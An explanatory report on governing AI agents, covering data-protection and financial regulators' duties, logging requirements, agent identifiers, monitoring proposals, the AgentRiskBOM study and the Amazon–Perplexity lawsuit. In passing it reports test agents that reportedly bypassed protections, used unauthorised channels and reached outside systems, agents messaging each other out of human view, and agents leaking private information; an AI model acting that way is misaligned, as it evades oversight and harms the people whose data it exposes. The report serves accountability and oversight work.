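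Companies that build models also seem less willing to take part in such surveys. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores them on their openness, found that they engaged less in 2025 than in 2024. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. In August 2026, Sandle (2026) reported on a study of how AI companies explain their use of data. Its main result, given in the title *Two-thirds of AI companies fail to clearly explain what happens*, concerns AI companies in general, not agents in particular.

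In June 2026, the AI Agent Index's website still presented the 2025 edition as its latest. That month the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) took a different approach, testing whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. The tests covered five kinds of risk, including failing to recognise that a password is sensitive and failing to distinguish colleagues from outsiders. An agent with a complete index entry could still pass a private remark to a client, as the recruitment agent did.

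## Data-protection and financial regulators: duties that depend on records

Developers can leave an entry in the AI Agent Index blank without breaking any law, but an organisation that uses an agent to process personal data owes legal duties to the people whose data the agent handles. To perform several of those duties, the organisation must know what the agent read and where the data went. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these duties, and banks and brokers also answer to financial regulators.

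### What the ICO expects to go wrong

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, gives the fullest statement of the regulator's concerns. The report forecasts risks and is not formal regulation, as the law firm Howes Percival points out in its summary, *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. But the report is firm that an agent is not a legal entity and that an organisation using one remains responsible for the data, even if it would prefer to blame the agent for a mistake.

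The ICO is concerned about "invisible processing", in which people do not know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights over it. This can happen without AI, for example when a company buys a marketing list. Agents make it more likely because data may pass between several agents that different organisations built to make different decisions.

The ICO also expects that some organisations will define their purposes too broadly. The law requires them to decide why they are collecting personal data and to tell people. When an agent chooses its own steps, organisations may be tempted to write a purpose that covers anything it might do. A purpose such as "managing our relationship with you" would cover almost any use, so a customer would learn almost nothing from it.

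Even a carefully written statement of purpose may not cover what the agent does. The ICO warns that agents may seek out new personal information without a person's knowledge, or reuse information an organisation collected for another purpose. Suppose a dental practice tells an agent to reduce missed appointments, and the agent starts checking patients' public social media posts to see who is on holiday. Nobody at the practice chose this use of the data, so its privacy notice does not mention it. Agents can also infer sensitive facts that nobody gave them, such as an illness. The law sets stricter conditions for using health data, and the ICO wants organisations to assess in advance whether their agents could make such inferences.

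The ICO also expects messages between agents, which people may never see, to make it harder for people to work out how and where agents use personal data, and to intervene. OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages of this kind six months later.

### Enquiries after the OpenAI incidents

On 8 October 2026 the ICO confirmed it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the enquiries concern recent tests and deployments in which agents reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

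These were only enquiries, and the ICO had found nobody in breach, as Neely (2026) stressed in *AI agents* on the day of the announcement. They may still cover conduct that California's incident-reporting law did not, because data-protection law has no threshold of deaths or billion-dollar losses and can apply to an internal test of an unreleased model. But it applies only to personal data, and OpenAI and Hugging Face have mainly described stolen credentials, source code and test data. The ICO may therefore find that only a small part of the incident falls within its powers.

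On the same day, the ICO announced that ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, adds that xAI would have been the eleventh, but the ICO paused that work when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. The changes include clearer information about data use and better ways for people to exercise their rights. They came out of a programme on model training, so they do little to help an employer find out what its agent did.

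The ICO also asked developers, deployers and other experts how they manage the data-protection risks of agents, with answers due by 20 November. It will use the answers in new guidance and in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026). *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) turns the call's six themes into questions for small firms, including whether a business knows which suppliers its agent passes data through and could name them to a customer.

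### Duties that an agent strains

An organisation must tell people why it uses their data, who receives it and what rights they have. If it did not get the data directly from them, it must tell them within a reasonable period, normally a month at most. It usually writes its privacy notice before the agent starts work. If the agent then finds a new source, the organisation must notice the new source before it can tell people about it.

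The organisation must also limit the data to what its purpose requires. The ICO says an organisation should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply this: some would open access gradually as an agent proves reliable, while others argued that an agent performs better with more context from the start. Excessive reading is easy to miss because an agent that reads 400 e-mails to find one delivery date gives the same answer as one that reads two.

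If a new use of data is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must assess that risk beforehand. The assessment describes what will happen to the data, but an agent decides much of that as it works. The assessor can still limit which systems the agent may open and which companies it may contact, and check the activity log to see whether it kept to those limits. The ICO is less confident about agents that staff create for a single task and delete straight afterwards. The data protection officer, who advises the organisation on the law, may never learn that they existed.

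An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must also tell them, let them contest the decision and provide a human to reconsider it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's limits on such decisions but kept these safeguards. The human reviewer needs to know which facts the agent used. If several agents contributed, the decisive step may have been an early one that nobody thought of as a decision, such as leaving a document out of a summary.

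### A customer asks where his data went

The right to a copy of one's data is a harder test of an organisation's records than any of these duties. Suppose an electricity supplier in Leeds uses an agent to answer customers. On 12 January a man writes in Polish that he has been off work since a stroke, and asks to pay his £640 bill in instalments. The agent sends his whole e-mail to an online translation service. It then sends his name, date of birth and address to a second service, which estimates what a household can afford. The agent uses that estimate to offer him eight payments of £80.

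He cannot afford them. On 2 March he asks the supplier for a copy of his data and the names of everyone who received it. The supplier normally has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. It cannot just answer "our technology partners". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Austrian postal service, that people are entitled to the actual names of recipients unless the organisation cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The High Court in England took a similar view in 2024.

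The supplier's log records which tools the agent used and when, but not the contents, to avoid duplicating customers' data. The agent's developer stored the full transcript for 30 days and deleted it on 11 February.

| What the customer wants to know | What the supplier can find | What it can tell him |
|---|---|---|
| What data it holds | His e-mail, account and payment plan, and a note in the agent's memory: "stroke, off work" | All of it, if staff think of searching the memory |
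| Who received it | Two tool names, "translate" and "affordability" | The companies behind the tools, once it has traced them |
| What each company received | Nothing | Whatever the two companies still hold |
| How the agent arrived at £80 | The offer, but not the estimate | An explanation only if the second service kept the estimate |

The translation tool passes its text to another company, which keeps no copies and cannot confirm what it received. The affordability service kept its record, which shows that it had confused the customer with the previous tenant, who earned more.

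The ICO gives a similar example, in which a lettings company's AI agent judges a prospective tenant using wrong information drawn from many sources. It warns that both the error and its effects may be hard to find and correct. In the Leeds case, the supplier must correct the mistake and normally tell everyone it gave the wrong data to, which requires the same list of recipients that it struggled to put together for the customer.

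The agent also sent the translation company an e-mail that mentioned the stroke. The supplier may have been entitled to share it if the company works only on the supplier's instructions under a suitable contract. If the agent picked the tool from a public catalogue and no contract exists, the supplier may have to treat the disclosure as a data breach. It must report a breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The supplier could not have become aware of this one until the customer wrote, seven weeks after the event. Poor monitoring therefore delays the report, as it does under the AI incident laws.

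This assumes that the supplier investigates properly. An employee in a hurry might search the account system, find the e-mail and the payment plan, and send only those. The reply would mention neither outside service, and the customer would have no reason to doubt it. Prettys' *Agentic AI*, a law firm's advice to employers, therefore recommends building systems that log access to data and produce records staff can use to answer such requests. It warns that adding these systems after an agent is in use is much harder.

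### The EU AI Act's rules on logs

An electricity supplier in Dublin would owe its customers much the same answers, because the UK's data-protection law grew out of the EU's. The EU's AI Act adds explicit rules on logs, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

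| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system, and tell affected workers and other people about its use |
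| 50 | Mostly the provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |

Article 50 is not limited to high-risk systems. It would help someone who receives an e-mail from an agent, but not someone whose data the agent put in the e-mail.

The recruitment agent from the first section would probably count as high-risk, because it selected candidates for a job. Under Article 13 its developer would have to explain how the firm could obtain and read the logs, information that buyers often cannot find today. Under Article 19 the developer would have to keep the logs for at least six months, so it could not delete them after 30 days. Even this modest minimum is slightly longer than Microsoft's standard audit service keeps its entries.

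The rules fit agents less well in other respects. Article 12 requires logs to help identify risks and let the deployer monitor the system, but for most systems it does not specify what the logs must contain. A provider might record every tool call and still leave out the names of the files the agent opened. A company also has to keep only the logs it controls, and in a chain of outside services each company controls only the logs from its own part.

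Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its intended purpose, and many office agents have no specific one. If a recruitment firm uses a general office assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 of the EU AI Act may treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would then be responsible for designing the logs of a product it did not build and cannot change.

None of the high-risk rules applies yet. An amendment in force since July postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The data-protection duties already apply, so for at least another year European deployers will have to decide for themselves what records those duties require.

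Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents in February 2026. The guidance treats an agent as a means by which an organisation processes data, so the organisation remains responsible, as it does in the ICO's view. It also discusses in detail agents' memory and the outside services they use. In the electricity case, these were the two places that a search of the customer's account would have missed.

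### What financial regulators have said

On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, set out its expectations of companies that develop or deploy agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as to regulated firms.

Technology companies that build AI agents may need the FCA's permission to operate. An agent that only provides information may fall outside financial regulation, but once it starts to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions, the company behind it must work out which of those activities need authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not change whether it needs authorisation.

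Banks and other regulated firms, along with their senior managers, remain responsible for an agent even when another company supplies it. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks this creates, and what controls they need. Those controls must work "in real time and in stress situations", according to the guidance as quoted in *AI Agent Governance*, an article by the software vendor Policy Authority. The FCA also notes that agents without strict access controls have reached sensitive systems and data even while pursuing legitimate aims.

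Albu's summary includes no specific duty to keep an activity log. A firm could hardly demonstrate its control over an agent without one, but the FCA appears to leave the log's contents and storage period to the firm. This is consistent with the FCA's statements that it plans no extra regulations for AI and prefers flexibility to detailed rules. In October it published examples of good and poor practice, and the law firm Latham & Watkins advised companies to be ready to produce evidence that they meet the regulator's expectations (reprinted in LawFuel's *Law & AI*, 2026).

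FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, takes a similar position. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 discussed the risks of agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Deschamps Marquis notes in *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* that these risks include agents acting beyond what the user intended and accidentally disclosing sensitive information. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, FINRA also lists auditability among the risks and advises firms to consider restricting what agents can access and tracking what they do.

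FINRA's 2026 oversight report uses the weak word "consider" and creates no new rules, but GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* says the report will guide FINRA's inspections in 2026. American brokers must already keep records of customers' orders for years. Those records would show that an agent had placed an order to sell shares, but not necessarily which documents it had read first.

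### When an agent moves a customer's money

Payment law is more specific than either regulator about what a firm has to prove. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and that no technical fault affected it. A record that somebody used the customer's login does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

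Consider a woman who tells her bank's agent to pay her roofer when his invoice arrives, up to a limit of £3,000. An e-mail comes in the roofer's name with an invoice for £2,750, but the account number belongs to a criminal. The agent pays it. She says that she agreed to pay the roofer and nobody else. The payment rules and the FCA's expectations together suggest what the bank should be able to produce:

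| Point in dispute | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did she authorise the agent to make payments? | The permission she gave, with its limits and the date it expires |
| Did she authorise this payment? | Her exact instruction, and any later approval, with the payee and amount she saw on the screen |
| What did the agent rely on? | The e-mail and invoice it read, and any earlier account details it compared |
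| Did the bank's controls work? | The result of the check on the payee's name, any alerts, and what staff did about them |
| Who was responsible for the agent? | The senior manager's name, and the assessment of risks and controls |

An ordinary payment record would contain the amount, the time, the account number and perhaps the result of the name check. The rest would have to come from the agent's own log. Customers generally have 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a bank that deletes this log after six months could lose it before a dispute begins. The AI Act would not resolve this for a European bank, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not payments.

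The bank's position is worse if the customer uses another company's agent. The bank receives only an instruction to pay, while the other company has the invoice and the wording of the customer's request. If the agent signed in with her password, the bank's log may show nothing unusual. The FCA expects firms to prepare for this. Albu reports that they should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also decide whether to accept payments ordered by agents at all. Refusing would be the safe choice for a bank that cannot obtain this evidence, but it would inconvenience customers whose agents work properly.

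### Whether existing law is enough

The regulators largely agree that agents need no separate body of law. Financial Institutions News reports that four British regulators, including the ICO and the FCA, agree that existing rules apply to agents. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA launched in January 2026, recommended neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). FINRA describes its rules as "technologically neutral," according to Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools* (2025).

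There are good reasons for this view. The duties to the customers in Leeds and at the bank do not depend on whether a person or an agent handled their data or money. Detailed rules could also be out of date before they took effect. The trade association UK Finance (2025) argues against introducing additional rules or guidance prematurely. Its members would have to pay for compliance, but a badly chosen logging standard could indeed write today's product designs into law.

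The objection is that existing law assumes an organisation knows where its data goes, and the ICO provides some evidence for this. It says that methods exist for reviewing what an agent did, but doubts whether organisations can monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests that they may have to rely on other agents to supervise them. It adds that dividing a task among several specialised agents may improve accuracy, but makes it harder to tell what data they used and where they made a decision. The four regulators' joint paper of March 2026 warns that agents could become black boxes and cause problems under consumer, contract and data-protection law. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says that agents expose gaps which sector-by-sector regulation "was not built to address".

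A strict regulator could reply that ignorance is no defence. The ICO points out that developers and deployers who lack full control over an agent's behaviour still decide whether to deploy it. On this view, the law was adequate, and the electricity supplier broke it by using an agent when it could not name the recipients of the data the agent shared.

That answer works best for large organisations that choose their agents deliberately. A bank can refuse to buy an agent unless the supplier provides full logs and keeps them for 13 months. A lettings agency with four employees has to accept whatever records come with the product, and may not know that its office software now includes an agent. An employer also cannot assess the risks of an agent that its staff installed in secret.

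The stronger case for reform is therefore narrow. Existing law is reasonably clear about who is liable when an agent misuses data, which gives deployers a reason to demand better records. It is much less clear about what an agent's log must contain, how long a company must keep it, and whether an outside service has to help a deployer it has never dealt with. The AI Act will cover some of this for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. The ICO's promised guidance and code could cover more of it for ordinary UK businesses. Until then, the ICO could fine the Leeds supplier for an incomplete reply, but that would not recover the transcript its developer deleted in February.

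## Proposals to make agents identifiable and their actions traceable

The electricity supplier in Leeds kept a log of its agent's work, but could not tell from it what the agent had told two outside companies about the customer. Researchers were already working on better records before most companies had agents. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan and eleven colleagues, brought the main ideas together. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines three ways to get it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

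### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier can be as simple as a line in a website request stating that an agent sent it. Designers have to decide which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. A bank may need to know which agent ordered a payment, while someone reading a customer-service e-mail may only want to know that no person wrote it.

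The identifier can also link to an agent card that names the companies behind the agent. If people report a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier in the transactions to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down. This works only if the identifier is hard to fake. Anybody could type a name like those on the German wiki, so a dependable identifier needs a digital signature that others can check.

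Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that software or a person can stop a harmful one. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on sending passwords outside the company. A monitor could also hold a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do with suspicious transactions. If the recruitment firm had banned health information in messages to clients, a monitor might have caught the remark about the candidate before the message was sent. Monitoring is much less effective against harms that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

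A monitor can check data without storing it. Chan and colleagues compare such a monitor to a filter on a messaging service, which can delete an abusive message without keeping a copy of the conversation. Some cloud providers already offer business customers language models with checks for abuse but little or no logging.

Activity logs help investigators examine what an agent did after the fact. The 2024 paper suggests separate logs for tool use, memory and written reasoning, because different people will need different ones. It also argues that some logs should be kept after an agent stops, since a user can start another agent with the same instructions and memory. An investigator might then need to combine both agents' logs to follow a single piece of work.

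*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which few people would do. This should make agents easier to follow than employees in one respect, but the paper finds that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot match.

### Who would hold the records

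The company that runs an agent for its users, usually the developer, is in the best position to apply all three measures because everything the agent receives and produces passes through the company's systems. The provider of an outside tool sees only the requests to its own service. A translation company could log the text an agent sent it, but would not know which mailbox the text came from.

When people run agents on their own machines, there may be no company to attach the identifier, run the monitor and keep the log. The user would have to do these things, and a user who intends harm will do none of them. Users can also build one agent from several companies' models, as the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh did.

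Chan and colleagues consider two ways to reach such agents. Companies that rent out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask those customers to show that they use identifiers or logs. That might reveal someone running thousands of agents, but it would miss OpenClaw on a single laptop. Or banks, websites and other services could refuse any agent without an identifier, though an agent could get around this by using the ordinary website as a person would.

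Refusing unidentified agents also gives a few companies a lot of power. If important services accept only agents from approved developers, people may have to use an agent that suits them badly or logs far more than it needs to. The paper suggests free certification by an independent body, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. People who run their own agents could then get an identifier without going through a large company.

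### What has been built since

In October 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* urged governments to support identifiers that would also show which developer is accountable. NIST included agent identity in the initiative it announced in February 2026. A common standard would help because websites cannot be expected to recognise a different type of identifier from every developer. But it would do little to identify agents that sign in with their users' passwords.

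Developers have built parts of all three measures for their own products. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites, Anthropic lets Enterprise customers retrieve records of Cowork sessions, and OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models when they use tools in tests. But few of the products in the AI Agent Index signed their requests.

Monitoring has also become harder in one respect since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable for the people overseeing them.

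### A list of what an agent can do

A log records what an agent did, but an employer also needs to know beforehand what it could do. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) call the lack of this information "capability opacity". This includes not knowing which data the agent can reach, what it keeps in memory, what it can change, which tasks it can delegate and what evidence it leaves behind.

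One proposed remedy adapts the bill of materials, a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies already publish such lists so customers can check whether a program contains a component with a known flaw. Such a list might show that an agent includes software for browsing the web, but it would not show whether the agent can send an e-mail without asking anyone.

AgentRiskBOM adds fields for the agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval rules, logs and links with other agents. Companies can mark a field "unknown", and they do not have to reveal passwords or the full text of their instructions. Part of a list for the recruitment agent might read as follows:

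| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What can it access? | The recruiter's whole mailbox, with her password. Personnel files, with a key that three other programs use |
| What can it remember? | Notes from any task, with no expiry date |
| What can it change? | Its own notes, and anything in the mailbox, because the password also allows sending and deleting |
| What can it delegate? | Writing and sending e-mail, to another supplier's agent, without approval |
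| What can it prove afterwards? | The developer's transcript, for 30 days. Names of personnel files opened. Nothing about the second agent's e-mail |

Somebody at the firm could have seen from this list, before the agent started work, that nothing prevented it from sending a candidate's private e-mails to a client. The list also shows a problem that the incident did not reveal, which is that the agent could have deleted everything in the mailbox when it only needed to read it. After the incident, the firm could have used the list to work out where to look for evidence, but could not have learned from it that the agent had passed on the remark about cancer treatment.

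Such lists are also useful when an agent changes. If the firm connects the agent to its payroll system, the agent can now read salaries, even though the model is the same. Dutta and Moharir call this "authority drift". Their software compares the old list with the new one so that a reviewer can look at the change before it takes effect.

### How well the list performed

To evaluate AgentRiskBOM, Dutta and Moharir made lists for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and CrewAI. They then compared the format with three existing types of list on 16 kinds of information, giving half a point for partial coverage. They also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether a list contained the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk.

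| Type of list | Kinds of information covered, of 16 | Applicable risk categories visible |
|---|---|---|
| Software components | 1 | 10.5% |
| AI models and how they were made | 1.5 | 20.9% |
| Machine-learning models and data | 2 | Not reported |
| AgentRiskBOM | 14 | 100% |

The researchers chose the 16 kinds of information themselves, and 13 of them describe things that AgentRiskBOM was designed to record and the older lists were not, so a large gap was almost inevitable. The result still shows that a company cannot rely on a list of software components to learn what an agent may do.

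In another test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the lists, such as removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their software detected and correctly classified all 33. But every change was to a field in a list, so the test does not show what would happen if somebody gave an agent a new password and forgot to declare it.

The software also gives each agent a risk score. When the researchers recalculated the scores with a second formula, the agents ranked in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match), but only 46% of them got the same label, such as "moderate" or "high". The label is therefore unreliable as a safety rating, and the researchers recommend using the score only to decide which agents to review first.

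Their most useful finding for an investigator is how well someone could reconstruct an incident involving each type of agent. On a scale of 0 to 100, coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.0. The second group may well include the agents that employers connect to confidential files.

The evaluation involved no live attacks and did not examine whether having the list helped reviewers make better decisions. Like the voluntary disclosures in the AI Agent Index, the list depends on accurate declarations, and an agent that an employee has installed in secret will have no list.

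### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows why a developer may not want its agent to carry an identifier. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. If the user has signed in to Amazon, the assistant works inside a private account that may contain addresses and years of past orders.

Amazon says it requires all agents in its store to act transparently, and that it told Perplexity not to use the Comet agent there. On 19 August 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier against the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

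In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately preventing it from identifying Perplexity's agent, Comet, and so interfering with Amazon's management of security risks. It added that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them secure. Amazon also made a commercial complaint that Comet worsened shopping, for example by not letting customers add products to an existing delivery.

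Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, and that Perplexity said its Comet assistant keeps users' login details on their own devices. In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

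On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon while Amazon's case against it continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) gives the terms of the dispute). eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way. The order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August.

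The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the process:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

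Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's directly. The federal law against hacking applies to anyone who enters a computer system without permission. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who enters Amazon's system. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

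Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

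A day earlier, Amazon had started to block Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself either and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

The August ruling settled who counts as entering Amazon's computers under hacking law, at least for an agent built like Comet. It did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. Amazon can still require this in its terms of use, so contracts between shops and their customers may settle the question before any standard does.

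An identifier would have let Amazon distinguish orders placed by Perplexity's agent, Comet, from those customers placed themselves. A customer who did not remember ordering a £900 camera could also find out from the shop whether an agent had placed the order. But the identifier would have let Amazon block Comet immediately, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to omit it. Developers may remain reluctant to identify their agents unless shops promise not to refuse agents merely for identifying themselves.

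Even a perfect identifier would not have shown Amazon what data left the account. The assistant's screenshots go from the user's computer to Perplexity, so Amazon can log the pages it sent but not the screenshots. If a screenshot showed a home address and a recent order for HIV medication, an investigator would have to learn that from Perplexity or the user's computer.

### When the log holds the secrets

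Logging everything an agent does would help make its actions traceable, but the log would also become a second store of any secrets the agent handles. A thief who could not get into the personnel system, the mailbox or the customer database may be able to get the same information from the log.

Suppose that a bus company uses an agent to handle requests for leave, under the supervision of a clerk, N. Shah. A driver writes that he is being treated for alcohol dependence and needs Thursdays off. The agent tells his depot manager both the day and the reason, although the manager needed only the day. The company could record this in three ways:

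| Version | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Full text | 14 October, 10:42. Leave agent, for N. Shah. Read e-mail from driver 2207: "I have started treatment for alcohol dependence and need Thursdays off." Sent to depot manager: "Driver 2207 is off on Thursdays for alcohol treatment." Model's stated reason: "The manager will want to know why." |
| Description only | 14 October, 10:42. Leave agent, for N. Shah. Read one e-mail from driver 2207. Sent one e-mail to depot manager. |
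| Encrypted, with controlled access | 14 October, 10:42. Leave agent, for N. Shah. Read and sent e-mail. Full text encrypted; two people must approve access. |

Encryption scrambles the text so that only someone with the right key can read it. In this example the system also records each time somebody opens an entry. The three versions give an investigator different answers:

| Question | Full text | Description only | Encrypted text |
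|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and for whom? | Yes | Yes | Yes, without opening the text |
| What did it read? | Yes | In part. One e-mail from the driver | Yes, once opened |
| What did it do or send, and to whom? | Yes | In part. The recipient but not the wording | Yes, once opened |
| Why? | In part. The model's stated reason | No | In part, once opened |
| Who found out, and when? | No | No | In part. Who opened the entry, and when |

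With the full text, the company could answer the driver's complaint in minutes. But a technician who searches the log to find out why the agent was slow that morning would also learn about the driver's treatment.

The description protects him from the technician, but it cannot show whether the agent revealed the reason for his leave. The company might find the message in its own mail system, but it would have no copy if the agent had sent the information to an outside service, as happened in Leeds.

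Adding a digital fingerprint of each message to the description would not help here, because a fingerprint matches only an exact copy, and the agent wrote a new sentence instead of forwarding the driver's e-mail.

The encrypted version looks best in the table, but the driver's protection depends largely on who controls the two keys. If his managers hold both, encryption protects him from thieves and technicians but not from the managers. The company could give one key to its data protection officer and the other to a staff representative. It would then need a plan for a lost key and for a night-time emergency when one keyholder is asleep.

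Encryption also makes it difficult to search the log for patterns, such as an agent regularly telling managers about illnesses. The company could monitor the text for these patterns before encrypting it. Neither monitoring nor encryption makes the entries more reliable. An encrypted log can still have gaps, as Copilot's log did, and nobody may notice them until somebody opens it.

Access to records can be limited by level of detail and by how many records are opened. Chan and colleagues distinguish between totals, records without names and records with names. They also distinguish between access to every record, to the results of an approved search, and to a single record on request. A regulator that wants to know how often agents disclose health information may need only totals. The driver's complaint would justify opening one record. For identifiable records, Chan and colleagues suggest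 that an independent third party could decide whether the reason for access is good enough.

Staff also have reason to worry that a log will be used to monitor them, even if it contains only descriptions. N. Shah's entries would show when she started work, how long she paused and whose requests took her longest. A manager could use them to judge her performance, or to find out which drivers had written to ask about leave. As people hand more work to agents, the agents' logs will reveal more about those people. Laws that require companies to keep logs rarely specify how much text to store, so many employers will have to decide that themselves.

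### Letting people see what affects them

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) proposes limiting what people must look at by starting from what could harm them. The proposal is for AI companions, agents that people treat as friends or partners. Some of these agents keep long-term memories, run while the user is away and send messages unprompted.

Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, including companions and assistants, and found large differences that a user would not notice in conversation. The assistant GAIA bases its facts about the user on what the user has said and excludes its own guesses. The companion Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user. When a user deletes a memory from Leon, another assistant, the program marks it as deleted but keeps it for a set period.

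The researchers also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. Several did not want to see everything. One woman worked hard to connect her companion to e-mail so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another let hers write anything in its diary but stepped in when it revealed her occupation in a public forum.

From this, Feng and colleagues derive a principle they call "protective visibility". Users need not review everything an agent writes, but they should always be able to inspect and correct any record about them, including the agent's inferences and what remains after a deletion. They should also be able to inspect and correct any action with effects outside their relationship with the agent, such as a public post, a purchase or a message to someone else.

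The evidence behind the principle is modest. The researchers did not run the programs, and they recruited all ten participants from one social media platform. Nine of the ten described their companions as romantic partners. The study also did not test whether people with this kind of access would notice and correct a harmful inference.

The principle could still help an employer decide what to show staff. A clerk who supervises an agent could skip its drafts and searches and check only the messages it sends and the facts it stores about people. At work, however, the person at risk is often not the user. Protective visibility would have let the recruiter, but not the candidate, inspect the e-mail about the candidate's health. To protect the candidate too, the firm would have to let people see what its agent has stored and sent about them, even if they have never used it.
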